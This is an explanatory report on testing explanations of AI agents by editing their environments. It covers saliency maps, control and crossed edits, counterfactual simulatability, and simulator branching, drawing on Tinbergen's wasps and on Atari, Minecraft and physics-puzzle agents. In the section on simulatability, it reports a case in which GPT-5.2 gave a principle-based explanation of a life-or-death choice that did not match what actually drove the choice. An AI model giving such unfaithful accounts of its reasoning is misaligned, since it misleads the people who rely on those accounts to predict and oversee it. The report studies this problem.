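# Testing explanations of AI agents by editing their environment

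## What attributions say about an agent, and what they leave open

An AI agent is a trained model that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. The model is usually a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, and researchers cannot read its reasons for an action directly. They therefore use attribution, which scores how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to an output. They use the scores to infer explanations such as "this agent heads for the coin". This explanation implies that if the coin were somewhere else, the agent would go there instead. Researchers can test this directly by moving the coin and watching where the agent goes.

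Biologists were editing animals' environments to test explanations of their behaviour long before there were neural networks to explain. In work published in 1932, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen asked how a female digger wasp finds her own nest, a covered hole in sandy ground, among those of her neighbours. As Gadagkar recounts in *How to Design Experiments in Animal Behaviour* (2018), Tinbergen laid about 20 pine cones in a ring around a nest in the morning. In the afternoon, while the wasp was out hunting, he moved the ring about 30 centimetres away and set it around a sham nest. If the wasp steered by the cones, she should now go to the sham nest; otherwise she should go to her own. Tinbergen tested 17 wasps, several times each, and they chose the sham nest in all 105 trials. When he put the cones back, they chose the real nest all 86 times.

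This showed that the wasps used the cones, but it took many more edits to find out which features of the cones mattered and how far the effect extended. The wasps could have been following the cones' smell rather than their appearance, so Tinbergen left cardboard plates scented with pine oil at the real nest and moved only the cones. The wasps followed the cones in all 29 trials, but the plates may have smelled too strong. He then tried cones soaked in alcohol to remove their scent, and finally cut the antennae off four trained wasps, which still made no mistakes. He also compared kinds of object, and according to Collett and Hempel de Ibarra (2023), in *An ‘instinct for learning’*, things that stick up from the ground worked better as landmarks than flat ones. Wasps were still misled by a ring a metre across, but the one wasp he managed to test with a two-metre ring searched for a long time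 and went home. Later research, which *Digger wasps Microbembex monodonta SAY (Hymenoptera, Crabronidae) rely exclusively on visual cues* summarises, found that homing insects also use distant landmarks and the panorama as a whole.

### Agents, observations and rollouts

Most of the vocabulary for artificial agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. The environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state and pays out a reward. The policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action. The return is the sum of rewards from now on,

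r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function is an expected return. V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent keeps following its policy, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. A trained network outputs only estimates of these quantities, and the estimates can be wrong.

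The agent often does not see the whole state. It receives an observation, which the environment produces from the state. Papers on Atari games, the usual test bed, tend to write s for the screen image, since the network receives nothing else. This report distinguishes the state from the observation because a researcher can change the image without changing the game. The same terms apply to a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a file system.

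| | Game-playing network | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Positions of player, enemies and coins in the game's memory | Files, web pages, databases and messages within its reach |
| Observation | The last few screen images | The text so far: instructions, tool results, its own earlier output |
| Action | A joystick move or button press | A message or tool call, written token by token (a token is a word or part of one) |
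| Policy | Probabilities of the possible moves | Probabilities of the next token, and so of whole tool calls |
| Value function | Often a separate output of the network | Same definition, but usually no output that estimates it |

A rollout is one run of the agent from a given starting point. Since the policy assigns probabilities to actions, two rollouts from the same start can end differently, so "the agent goes to the coin" describes how often it does so over many rollouts.

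### Four ways to compute a saliency map

When the input is an image, an attribution can be a heat map over it, called a saliency map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes four types of these maps in work on game-playing agents.

The oldest of them uses gradients. It asks how fast an output would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter and everything else stayed the same. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the absolute value of this rate of change for every pixel of the input frames:

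saliency = |∂V(s)/∂s|

The full table of such derivatives is a Jacobian, hence the name "Jacobian saliency". They drew a second map for the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright at the horizon, where new cars appear, and at the score display. The advantage map became bright only when a car was immediately ahead. A gradient map takes little compute, but it shows only the effect of tiny changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) also object in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the direction of the gradient often doesn't correspond to any change a real frame could undergo.

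Their own method is perturbation: damage a small patch of the image and see what happens to the output. First they make a blurred copy B of the current frame I. Then they choose a point and build a mask M, a bell-shaped spot that is strongest at that point and fades to zero around it. They blend the two images so that only the neighbourhood of the point is blurry:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M (pixel by pixel)

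Both versions go through the network, with earlier frames left intact. The score for that point is half the squared change in the policy's logits u, the raw numbers that the network converts into action probabilities:

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

They repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map of an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 blurred images. Replacing u with V gives a map for the value estimate.

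Object masking works with whole things instead of patches. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find each object on the screen by matching it against stored pictures, paint over it with the background colour, and subtract:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the image without the object. This score has a sign. If w is positive, the network's estimate drops when the object disappears, and Iyer and colleagues call the object "good"; if w is negative, the estimate rises, and the object is "bad".

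Attention weights need no damaged images at all, because the network computes them anyway. In the Atari agent of Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, a first stage turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell x has a key k(x), a list of numbers to match against, and a value v(x), a list of numbers to pass on (no relation to the value function). The agent's memory issues a query q, and the weight of a cell depends on how well its key matches:

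A(x) = exp(q·k(x)) / Σ exp(q·k(y)), summed over all cells y

The rest of the network receives only the weighted sum of the v(x), so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Four such queries run in parallel, and each produces a map.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor of three cells and can go left or right. It observes the brightness of the cells, (x₁, x₂, x₃), where a coin has brightness 1 and an empty cell 0. In training the coin is always on the right, so the observation is (0, 0, 1). Take two networks:

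- Network A gives "left" the logit 2x₁ and "right" the logit 2x₃.
- Network B gives "left" the logit 0 and "right" twice the brightness of the brightest cell.

On the training frame, both networks produce the logits (0, 2) and go right with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88. When the coin is wiped out, both produce (0, 0), so the perturbation score of the coin's cell is ½(0² + 2²) = 2. Wiping an empty cell changes nothing, so its score is 0. The gradient of the "right" logit is 2 at the coin and 0 elsewhere for both. If the logits were Q-values, object masking would give the coin w = 2 − 0 = +2 in both. An attention head whose query scored 3 against the coin's cell and 0 against the empty cells would put e³/(e³ + 2), or about 0.91, of its weight on the coin, whichever network it fed.

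When the coin is on the left instead, network A goes left with probability 0.88, while network B goes right with the same probability. Their attribution maps from the training frame are identical, even though A heads for the coin and B goes right whenever it sees one.

### From a bright patch to a claim

A high attribution score shows only that, in this frame and under this kind of disturbance, an output of the network is sensitive to these pixels. The change in output may not affect the agent's actions. If a blur raises every logit by 3, for example, the perturbation score is large, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between logits. Mott and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities when they apply the blur method to their own agent. Value maps can mislead in a similar way. In an agent with separate policy and value outputs,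 the value output plays no part in choosing actions during play, so if the game's score display is bright on a value map, this may mean only that the displayed score helps to predict future reward.

The score also doesn't identify which property of an object matters. Blurring a coin changes its colour, shape and position together, just as moving a pine cone in Tinbergen's wasp experiment moves both its look and its smell. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) partially addresses this problem in a game with tanks, cities and forts. It produces saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time: turning a friend into an enemy, making a big object small, or changing the object's health by 30%. Such a map can separate the effect of size from that of allegiance, but it still describes only the network's output in a single situation, not how the agent goes on to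 behave.

The agent does not necessarily pursue the bright object. The gradient map takes an absolute value and the perturbation map takes a square, so a coin to chase and a monster to flee can look the same. Object masking keeps the sign, and Iyer and colleagues interpret a positive value as meaning that the object gives the agent future reward. But a positive value shows only that the network's estimate is lower without the object. A harmless marker that always appears next to a reward could produce the same value.

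Dark areas can mislead too. If Network B sees two coins, erasing either one leaves the brightness of the brightest cell unchanged, so both coins score zero even though the agent would behave differently without both. Mott and colleagues add that perturbation maps cannot reveal a decision that depends on something absent from the frame.

Attention weights are part of the computation, but a weight measures only how much of a cell gets through, not what the later layers do with it. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports that, in tests on models that classify text, randomly shuffling the attention weights often changed the output very little. This is less of a problem for an agent like Mott and colleagues', whose only view of the screen passes through the attention step, but it still applies because both toy networks could receive their input from the same attention head.

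People also find it hard to relate a saliency map to an agent's behaviour. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants short clips of Ms. Pac-Man with saliency maps and asked whether the maps came from the clip, which was true half the time. The participants were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Saliency maps are still a good source of ideas about what to test, though few of the published claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed came with a test. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up saliency over whole objects and follow it through training. They state that such profiles alone still cannot establish that the policy uses a feature, and they pair the profiles with measurements of behaviour.

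### Where to make the edit

Atrey and colleagues describe the agent and its game as a causal chain. The game's state determines the pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, the logits determine the action, and the action changes the state. Researchers can intervene at any link, and the link they choose determines which claims the result can support or undermine.

Perturbation and masking change the pixels but not the game itself. The resulting image may be one that the game could not have drawn, in which case the network's response to it may mean little. Mott and colleagues made a more realistic edit of this kind in the submarine game Seaquest by pasting an extra enemy fish into the images the agent received. The agent turned and fired at it. Because the fish was not in the game's own state, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This mismatch between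 image and game does no harm when testing a single reaction, but it grows over a longer rollout.

When a researcher edits the environment state, every later observation agrees with the change, so the agent can act on it for as long as the rollout lasts. For example, if a researcher adds a fish to a game's memory, the game draws it, moves it and lets it die. The equivalent for a language model is to change a file on disk. If the researcher rewrites only the tool result that quotes the file, an agent that opens the file again finds the old text. A state edit is the kind of edit that can test a claim about what an agent pursues, but the situation it creates, though possible, may be one the agent never met in training.

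Other edits change the network instead of the environment. The researcher overwrites an activation (the number that a unit outputs for a given input), changes a weight, or cuts a connection. For instance, Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaled the rest, and the agent's scores on four games did not drop. This is evidence that the agent mostly uses information from the regions it attends to strongly, but it is no evidence about how the agent uses that information.

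Editing the environment and editing the network test different claims. "The agent goes to the coin wherever the coin is" is a claim about behaviour in many states, and moving the coin tests it. "This unit carries the coin's position" is a claim about the network. Moving the coin cannot settle it, because two networks can go to the same coin using different internal computations. Overwriting the unit can, although the new value may be one that no real observation would produce. An explanation drawn from a saliency map often contains both claims in one sentence, and an edit that confirms one leaves the other untested.

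## Turning an explanation into a prediction that can fail

Atrey and colleagues counted how often researchers test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers that cited work on the four kinds of map and found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in total. In every claim, the researchers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation. They gave further evidence for only 3.

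Annasamy and Sycara tested two of the three claims in a 2019 paper by editing the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, their maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions from training, so they added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet alone and carried on as before. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left. When they turned the triangular formation of enemy ships upside down, it kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim is about Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface for oxygen. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal suspected that their agent had not learned this, ran it several times and found that it died mainly of suffocation. This supports their claim, but they did not edit the game.

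Later papers quote the result as 7% (3 of 46). That figure is rough because 17 of the 46 claims, all untested, come from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. Without that paper, the share would be 3 of 29, or about 10%.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count for game-playing agents. Beylier and colleagues still cited the 7% in 2025, and Saulières, whose survey lists 32 works on saliency maps in reinforcement learning, refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. The nearest later count is a pilot study of research on language models, reported in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026). They compared the wording of 186 claims about the insides of models, taken from 50 papers, with the methods behind them. In 150 cases the method involved some intervention on the model, which is standard practice in that field.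 The wording was still stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of the claims, for example when researchers wrote "the circuit" after showing only that certain parts of the network affect the output. An AI model rated the claims. The share fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues excused conventional phrases, and to 42% when the same model rated the claims again through an automated pipeline.

Some of the 46 claims were worded so that no experiment could refute them. Atrey and colleagues give an example from a paper on Seaquest, a game in which the player is supposed to rescue divers. The agent is said to shoot at a diver because the diver is "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". Anyone can check whether the agent shoots, but it's unclear what would show that it had not misunderstood. An agent that fires at everything in front of it would also shoot at divers, without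 mistaking them for enemies. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to replace "misunderstood" with something the agent does. For example, the researcher could predict that the agent will fire at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same place, and more often than at a harmless object of the same size.

### A template for claims

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

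{set of concepts X} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

The concepts are things a person would name when looking at the screen, such as a ball or a score. The representation is something the network computes from the pixels, and the behaviour is what the agent does over many frames. The paper uses this form to state three hypotheses of its own about the games Breakout and Amidar, then tests them by changing the games.

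One of the 46 claims comes from Nikulin and colleagues, who noticed that their Seaquest agent's attention gathered around the oxygen bar as oxygen ran low, and that the submarine then surfaced. In the template, this becomes "the oxygen bar is salient ⇒ the agent has learned to read how much oxygen is left, resulting in surfacing when the oxygen is low." A researcher can test this by setting the oxygen to nearly empty just after the submarine has refilled. If the explanation is right, the agent should go straight back up.

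The template requires the researcher to name a behaviour, which the diver claim did only in part, but it has no slot for a rival explanation. Oxygen runs down steadily in normal play, so a low bar also means that a long time has passed since the last refill. An agent with a memory could surface at regular intervals without using the bar, and in ordinary games it would look the same as an agent that uses it.

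### Predicting change and predicting no change

If the oxygen bar makes the agent surface, changing the oxygen level should change when it surfaces. Changing something the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as the score, should make no difference. This second edit, called a control edit, should be about as large and visible as the main one.

A good test includes both an edit that should change the agent's behavior and one that shouldn't, because an agent can easily pass either one for the wrong reason. Neural networks often react badly to anything unfamiliar, so an agent might behave differently after an edit to the oxygen bar just because the screen looks odd. If an equally odd-looking score display disrupts it just as much, the reaction isn't specific to the oxygen bar. An agent that ignores the screen altogether will pass every test in which nothing is supposed to change.

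Annasamy and Sycara's two edits both tested predictions of no change. A memorising agent should behave as it did in training, and theirs did. But an agent that had never learned to look for pellets where they added the extra one would also have ignored it. They could also have predicted a change, for instance that the agent would get lost if Ms. Pac-Man started somewhere she had never been in training.

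### Separating an explanation from its rivals

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a corridor and turns left into an opening with a red sign beside it. A saliency map highlights the sign, so the engineers think the robot turns when it sees the sign. But in training the sign was always ten steps from the start, so the robot may instead turn left after ten steps.

The engineers can vary two things separately. They can take the sign away, and they can move the starting point so that the opening is only six steps away. Crossing the two factors gives four conditions:

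| Red sign | Steps to the opening | If the robot reads the sign | If it turns after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 | Turns in | Turns in |
| Present | 6 | Turns in | Drives past |
| Absent | 10 | Drives past | Turns in |
| Absent | 6 | Drives past | Drives past |

If the engineers both remove the sign and shorten the distance, the robot should drive past under either explanation, so the result won't show which one is right. They have to change one factor and keep the other. This can also reveal possibilities they hadn't considered. If the robot needs both cues, it will drive past whenever one is missing. If it turns in when only one cue is present, whichever it is, then either cue may be enough, or the robot may turn into every opening. The engineers can distinguish these last two possibilities by testing it with no sign and six steps.

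Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the engineers' minds. Suppose that, because of the saliency map, they give "it reads the sign" a probability of 0.7 and "it turns after ten steps" the remaining 0.3. They leave the sign up, move the start closer and see the robot turn in. Their new probability is

P(sign | turns in) = 0.7 × P(turns in | sign) / [0.7 × P(turns in | sign) + 0.3 × P(turns in | steps)]

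A robot that reads signs should turn into the opening with probability 0.9, allowing for occasional mistakes. A step-counting robot's behavior depends on how far the edit moves the start. If the start moves by one step, the robot might still end up in the opening with probability 0.6, because the opening is wide and the wheels slip. If the start moves by four steps, the probability falls to 0.1.

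| Edit | P(turns in), sign reader | P(turns in), step counter | Belief in "reads the sign" if it turns in | Belief if it drives past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one step closer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18) ≈ 0.78 | 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12) ≈ 0.37 |
| Start four steps closer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) ≈ 0.95 | 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.21 |

Both edits have the same predicted result, but the small one should make the engineers only slightly more confident. Repeating the small edit helps if the wheels slip differently each time, and five successes in a row would also raise their confidence to about 0.95. Repeating it helps much less if the 0.6 reflects their doubt about whether the opening is wide enough to catch a step counter, since the width is the same on every run.

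The calculation also assumes that there are only two possible explanations. Suppose the robot follows a scratch on the wall next to the sign. Moving the start leaves the sign and the scratch together, so the robot turns in, and the engineers become 95% confident in the wrong explanation.

### Stating the direction, size and threshold in advance

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) sharpen a vague claim in stages, using the example of neurons that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of how a deep network functions cannot fail, because it's unclear what would count against it. A prediction that such neurons exist can fail, but they might exist without mattering. A better prediction gives the direction of an effect, namely that switching the neurons off will lower the network's accuracy. The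 strongest version also predicts that switching off more selective neurons will cause larger drops in accuracy on images that contain their feature. Leavitt and Morcos then add a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on features spread across many neurons. If so, removing such a combination should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

The engineers can do the same for the robot. They can replace "the sign matters" with a prediction that the robot will turn in on at least 80 of 100 runs with the sign six steps away, and on at most 20 with no sign and ten steps. Predictions of no change need a threshold too, because two sets of rollouts rarely match exactly. The engineers might predict that repainting the floor will shift the rate by less than 10 percentage points. A margin of 2 points would be too strict for 100 runs, because the rate would often shift by more than that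 by chance. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses a similar rule for models that output a number. A predictor has to choose "higher", "lower" or "similar", where "similar" means a change of less than 5%.

With thresholds like these, the engineers can judge the explanation. It passes if the edits have the predicted results, partly passes if they have those results only in part or only in some conditions, and fails if the results contradict it.

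If nobody sets a threshold before a test, the same number can look like a success or a failure. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in a small language model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 examples from a general collection of text, the previous token received the most attention in 42% of cases. A reader could conclude that the label is wrong more often than it is right, or that 42% is high given how many other tokens the head could attend to.

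### Can someone use the explanation to predict the model?

Another approach is to give people the explanation and see whether they can predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies this criterion, called counterfactual simulatability, to language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say "yes" about penguins too, and if it says "no", the explanation was misleading. The paper defines precision as the share of these predictions that are correct. Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise.

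Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, since the reader might have predicted just as well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had AI models make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation, and calculated

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, a gain of 33%. Across 18 language models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and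 the women, it swerved. The explanation had wrongly implied that the swap would not change the model's choice.

The criterion also works for explanations drawn from attributions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) scored the parts of a passage by their influence on a model's answer, then put the top-scoring part into a sentence beginning "The model mainly relies on". A second model used this explanation to predict the first model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the second model's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word changed it by about a point at most, sometimes for the worse. The first model's own step-by-step reasoning helped more, by 18 to 24 points. However, the reasoning of one model, Llama, added 24 points when predicting Llama's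 own answers and still added 18 on average when predicting other models' answers. So most of the benefit probably came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage rather than from anything specific to Llama.

The score depends heavily on which changed inputs the researchers choose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) kept the explanations fixed and compared seven ways of producing the changed inputs. Language models wrote three of the sets freely, and the other four followed set recipes, such as swapping a key word or changing "all" to "some". Explanations usually helped a weaker AI judge most when a key word had changed, while changes like "all" to "some" were among those where they helped a stronger judge most. The average gain was about half as large for the stronger judge, which already predicted fairly well without explanations.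 *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) likewise found that explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

In a test with 28 participants, the explanations raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%. The change for each kind of follow-up question ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, a difference of only a few answers because each kind had 100 questions. The explanations also made participants much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

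Mayne and colleagues also argue that a test's validity depends on how the changed inputs are chosen. They object that changing a single factor can miss cues that work in combination, and that artificial edits can produce implausible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. They instead take pairs of similar cases from real data that differ in at most two features. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it also tends to preserve the correlations that make rival explanations hard to tell apart. If the engineers tested their robot only in ordinary corridors, where the sign is always ten steps from the start, "it reads the sign" and "it turns after ten steps" would both predict its behavior perfectly.

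## Editing the environment without changing more than intended

The engineers take down the red sign to test whether the delivery robot reads it. Removing it also exposes the bare wall behind and makes the corridor unlike any the robot has driven along before. If the robot now drives past the opening, any of these changes could be the reason.

How much an edit changes depends partly on where it enters the causal chain from state to action. At each step t, that chain can be written

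sₜ → oₜ = F(sₜ) → u(oₜ, mₜ) → aₜ → sₜ₊₁

Here F is whatever turns the state sₜ into the observation oₜ, such as the code that draws a game's screen or the tool that copies a file into a language model's input. mₜ is anything the agent remembers, and u is the network's outputs, which determine the action aₜ.

| Where the edit enters | In a game | For a language model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | Move an enemy in the game's memory | Change a file on disk |
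| Observation | Blur part of the screen image | Change the tool result that quotes the file |
| Network | Set a unit's activation to zero | Set a unit's activation to zero |
| Action | Replace the agent's move with a random one | Block a tool call |
| Rules | Make enemies chase the player | Make a search tool rank its results differently |

Changing the environment's rules affects every later step. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) suggests treating such a change as a test of transfer to a new task.

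### Distortions, semantics-preserving edits and fat hands

Atrey and colleagues sort edits by whether they change the pixels, the game state and the concepts a person would use to describe the scene.

A distortion, such as blurring or the faint noise that attackers add to an image to fool a classifier, changes only the pixels. A semantics-preserving edit changes the pixels and the state but keeps the concept under test. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. If a researcher mirrors the bricks, ball and paddle from left to right, a gap in the wall is still a gap, and the ball and paddle are still in the same position relative to it. An agent that aims at gaps should aim at the mirrored gap.

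A "fat-hand" or confounded edit is meant to change one thing but also changes something else that matters. The term "fat-hand" comes from the literature on causal modelling. The paper's example is teleporting the player to a new position. In a maze game, this also changes how far away every enemy is and which paths are within reach.

The class of an edit depends on the explanation being tested. Mirroring the Breakout screen preserves "there is a gap" but not "there is a gap on the left", so the edit is clean for an explanation that mentions only a gap but confounded for one that mentions its side. The scheme also has no separate class for an edit that deliberately changes only the concept of interest, such as emptying the oxygen bar in Seaquest. Such an edit changes pixels, state and concept, as a fat-hand edit does, and the two differ only in what the researcher intended.

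Blurring produces images that the game could never draw. A Breakout ball has sharp edges, and no setting of the game's memory produces a ball that is partly blended into the background. There are also far more possible images than game states, so an arbitrary change to the pixels will almost always produce an image the game can't draw. The network was never trained on such images. Painting over an object with the background colour can produce a frame that the game could draw. For example, a Ms. Pac-Man maze with one pellet painted over may look exactly like a maze in which the player has eaten that pellet.

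### Rewriting a game or overwriting its memory

The owners of the Atari games never published their source code, so researchers who want to edit a game's state must either rewrite the game or alter its memory. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote three games for *Toybox*: Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar. In Amidar, the player walks along a grid, earning points for each new stretch of line and avoiding enemies. A researcher can pause a Toybox game at any moment, export its state as text, change a value and resume.

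A rewritten game may differ from the original in ways nobody notices. Tosch and colleagues had no specification to work from when they rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders for Toybox, and even the official Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist. To check whether agents learned equally well in both versions, they trained 30 agents per game with three algorithms. Scores and rankings were similar in Breakout and Amidar. Scores in Space Invaders were not comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

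Overwriting the memory keeps the original game. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) used published maps of which memory cells hold which properties to make 50 variations of 16 games. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. But an edit may not last. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50. Overwriting cell 21 works, but a new value in cell 50 has no effect and is replaced at the next step. A researcher who tried only cell 50 might conclude that the opponent's position doesn't affect the agent. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reading the state back a few frames after the edit.

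Memory edits can't change parts of a game that are fixed in its program, such as the ladders in the climbing game Kangaroo. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the ladders, artwork or rules in the source code. However, agents trained on the original games do not transfer directly to the rewritten ones, because even small differences in implementation disrupt their play. To test an explanation of an existing agent, a researcher therefore needs the game it was trained on. With JAXtari, the researcher can instead train a new agent for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, but must then derive a new explanation from that agent.

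### Level generators and 3D worlds

A level generator builds a new level from a random number called a seed. It varies only what its programmer chose to vary. In CoinRun, for example, the layout differs between levels, but the coin is always at the far end. Changing the rule that places the coin edits every level at once. Generators can also produce unsolvable levels, on which an agent's failure is uninformative. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) exclude such levels from their physics-puzzle simulator, Interphyre, by searching a grid of possible actions for each level and keeping the level only if at least one action solves it. They supply 10,000 seeds that pass this test for each of 25 puzzles.

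In a 3D world like Minecraft, researchers can build the scene they need out of blocks. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studied an agent called VPT, which chops trees at the start of nearly every game. The researchers suspected that it might mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk. They first looked for villagers who happened to be standing under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked these villagers, but it stopped when they ran away. So the researchers surrounded a villager with four invisible barrier blocks and put leaves and logs above its head. This made the encounter repeatable, but it changed several things at once, because the barriers also stopped the villager from moving and kept the agent at a distance.

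### Saving a state and branching from it

For a cleaner comparison, the researcher saves the simulator's complete state, restores it twice, and makes the edit in only one copy. Both copies have the same history, so any difference between them comes from the edit or from chance.

An Interphyre puzzle may require two objects to touch for three seconds, so a complete saved state has to include how long they have already been touching, as well as their positions and speeds. Interphyre can also save the state when a chosen event happens, such as a collision, instead of at a fixed time step. This is useful because the same collision happens at different times in different levels.

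Chandra and colleagues demonstrate the method on a catapult puzzle. A red ball drops onto one end of a lever and launches a green ball, which has to reach a blue ball in a basket. In the level with seed 8, the green ball bounces off a black ball (the "deflector") on the way, while in the level with seed 5 it flies straight in. The researchers saved each run when the red ball hit the lever, let it continue for 30 steps until the green ball was in the air, and then made one change.

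| Change | Seed 8: bounces off the deflector | Seed 5: flies straight in |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success | Success |
| Remove the deflector | Failure | Success |
| Shrink the red ball | Success | Failure |

So the deflector matters to only one of the two strategies for solving this puzzle, and the red ball's size matters only to the other. If a researcher averaged the results of many levels, half of each type, each edit would seem to cause failure about half the time, and both objects would look moderately important. The researcher has to sort the runs by strategy first. The demonstration covers only two levels, and a search program found the placements of the red ball, so it shows which objects the outcome depends on, not what an agent attends to. But the same problem arises with any agent that has more than one way of doing a task.

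Branching also works when other agents are present. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) have a language model query a driving simulator to explain a car's behaviour. The model can request that a vehicle turn at a given moment, and the simulator rolls back to that moment, forces the turn and continues from there. The model can also request that a vehicle be absent, but the simulator then removes it from the start of the simulation. The other cars may therefore be in different places by the moment in question, so the edit can change more than that vehicle's presence.

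If the game or the agent draws random numbers, two branches can diverge even without an edit. JAXtari stores the source of its random numbers in the game state, so a copy of the state generates the same random numbers. If the agent samples its actions, the researcher can either fix the agent's random numbers in the same way or run each branch many times.

### How an edit can mislead, and what to do about it

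The most common problem is that an edit changes several factors at once. The remedies are control edits, which reproduce the side effects without the intended change, and crossed edits like those in the robot's corridor. For the Minecraft scene, control edits would include a villager behind barriers with no leaves, and leaves and logs with no villager.

Tosch and colleagues needed two crossed edits to test whether an Amidar agent had learned to avoid enemies. Moving the enemies had no lasting effect at first, because in the original game they follow a fixed timetable and jump back to their scheduled places. The researchers therefore gave the enemies new rules of movement, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight, and started them close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well. The researchers found that it was using up its jumps, which carry the player past enemies,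 at the beginning of the game, so they disabled jumping. The agent then scored about as well as before with the enemies in their usual starting places, but died quickly when they started nearby and were off the timetable. Either edit alone would have suggested that the agent could cope with enemies. The run with no jumping and enemies in their usual starting places also served as a control, ruling out the loss of jumping as the whole explanation for the quick deaths.

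An edit can also make the task harder, or even impossible. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 different angles, and the agent scored nothing when the ball started horizontally. Breakout has no gravity, so a horizontal ball bounces between the side walls forever, and no player could have scored. In less obvious cases, one way to check is to train a new agent on the edited game and see how well it does. In *HackAtari*, agents trained on ordinary Boxing scored about 91 in that game and about 2 when they could punch with only one arm. Agents trained with one arm scored about 82, so the handicap accounts for little of the drop. This check doesn't work if the new agent learns nothing. In Donkey Kong without the falling barrels, both the original agents and the newly trained ones scored 0, although people found this version easy.

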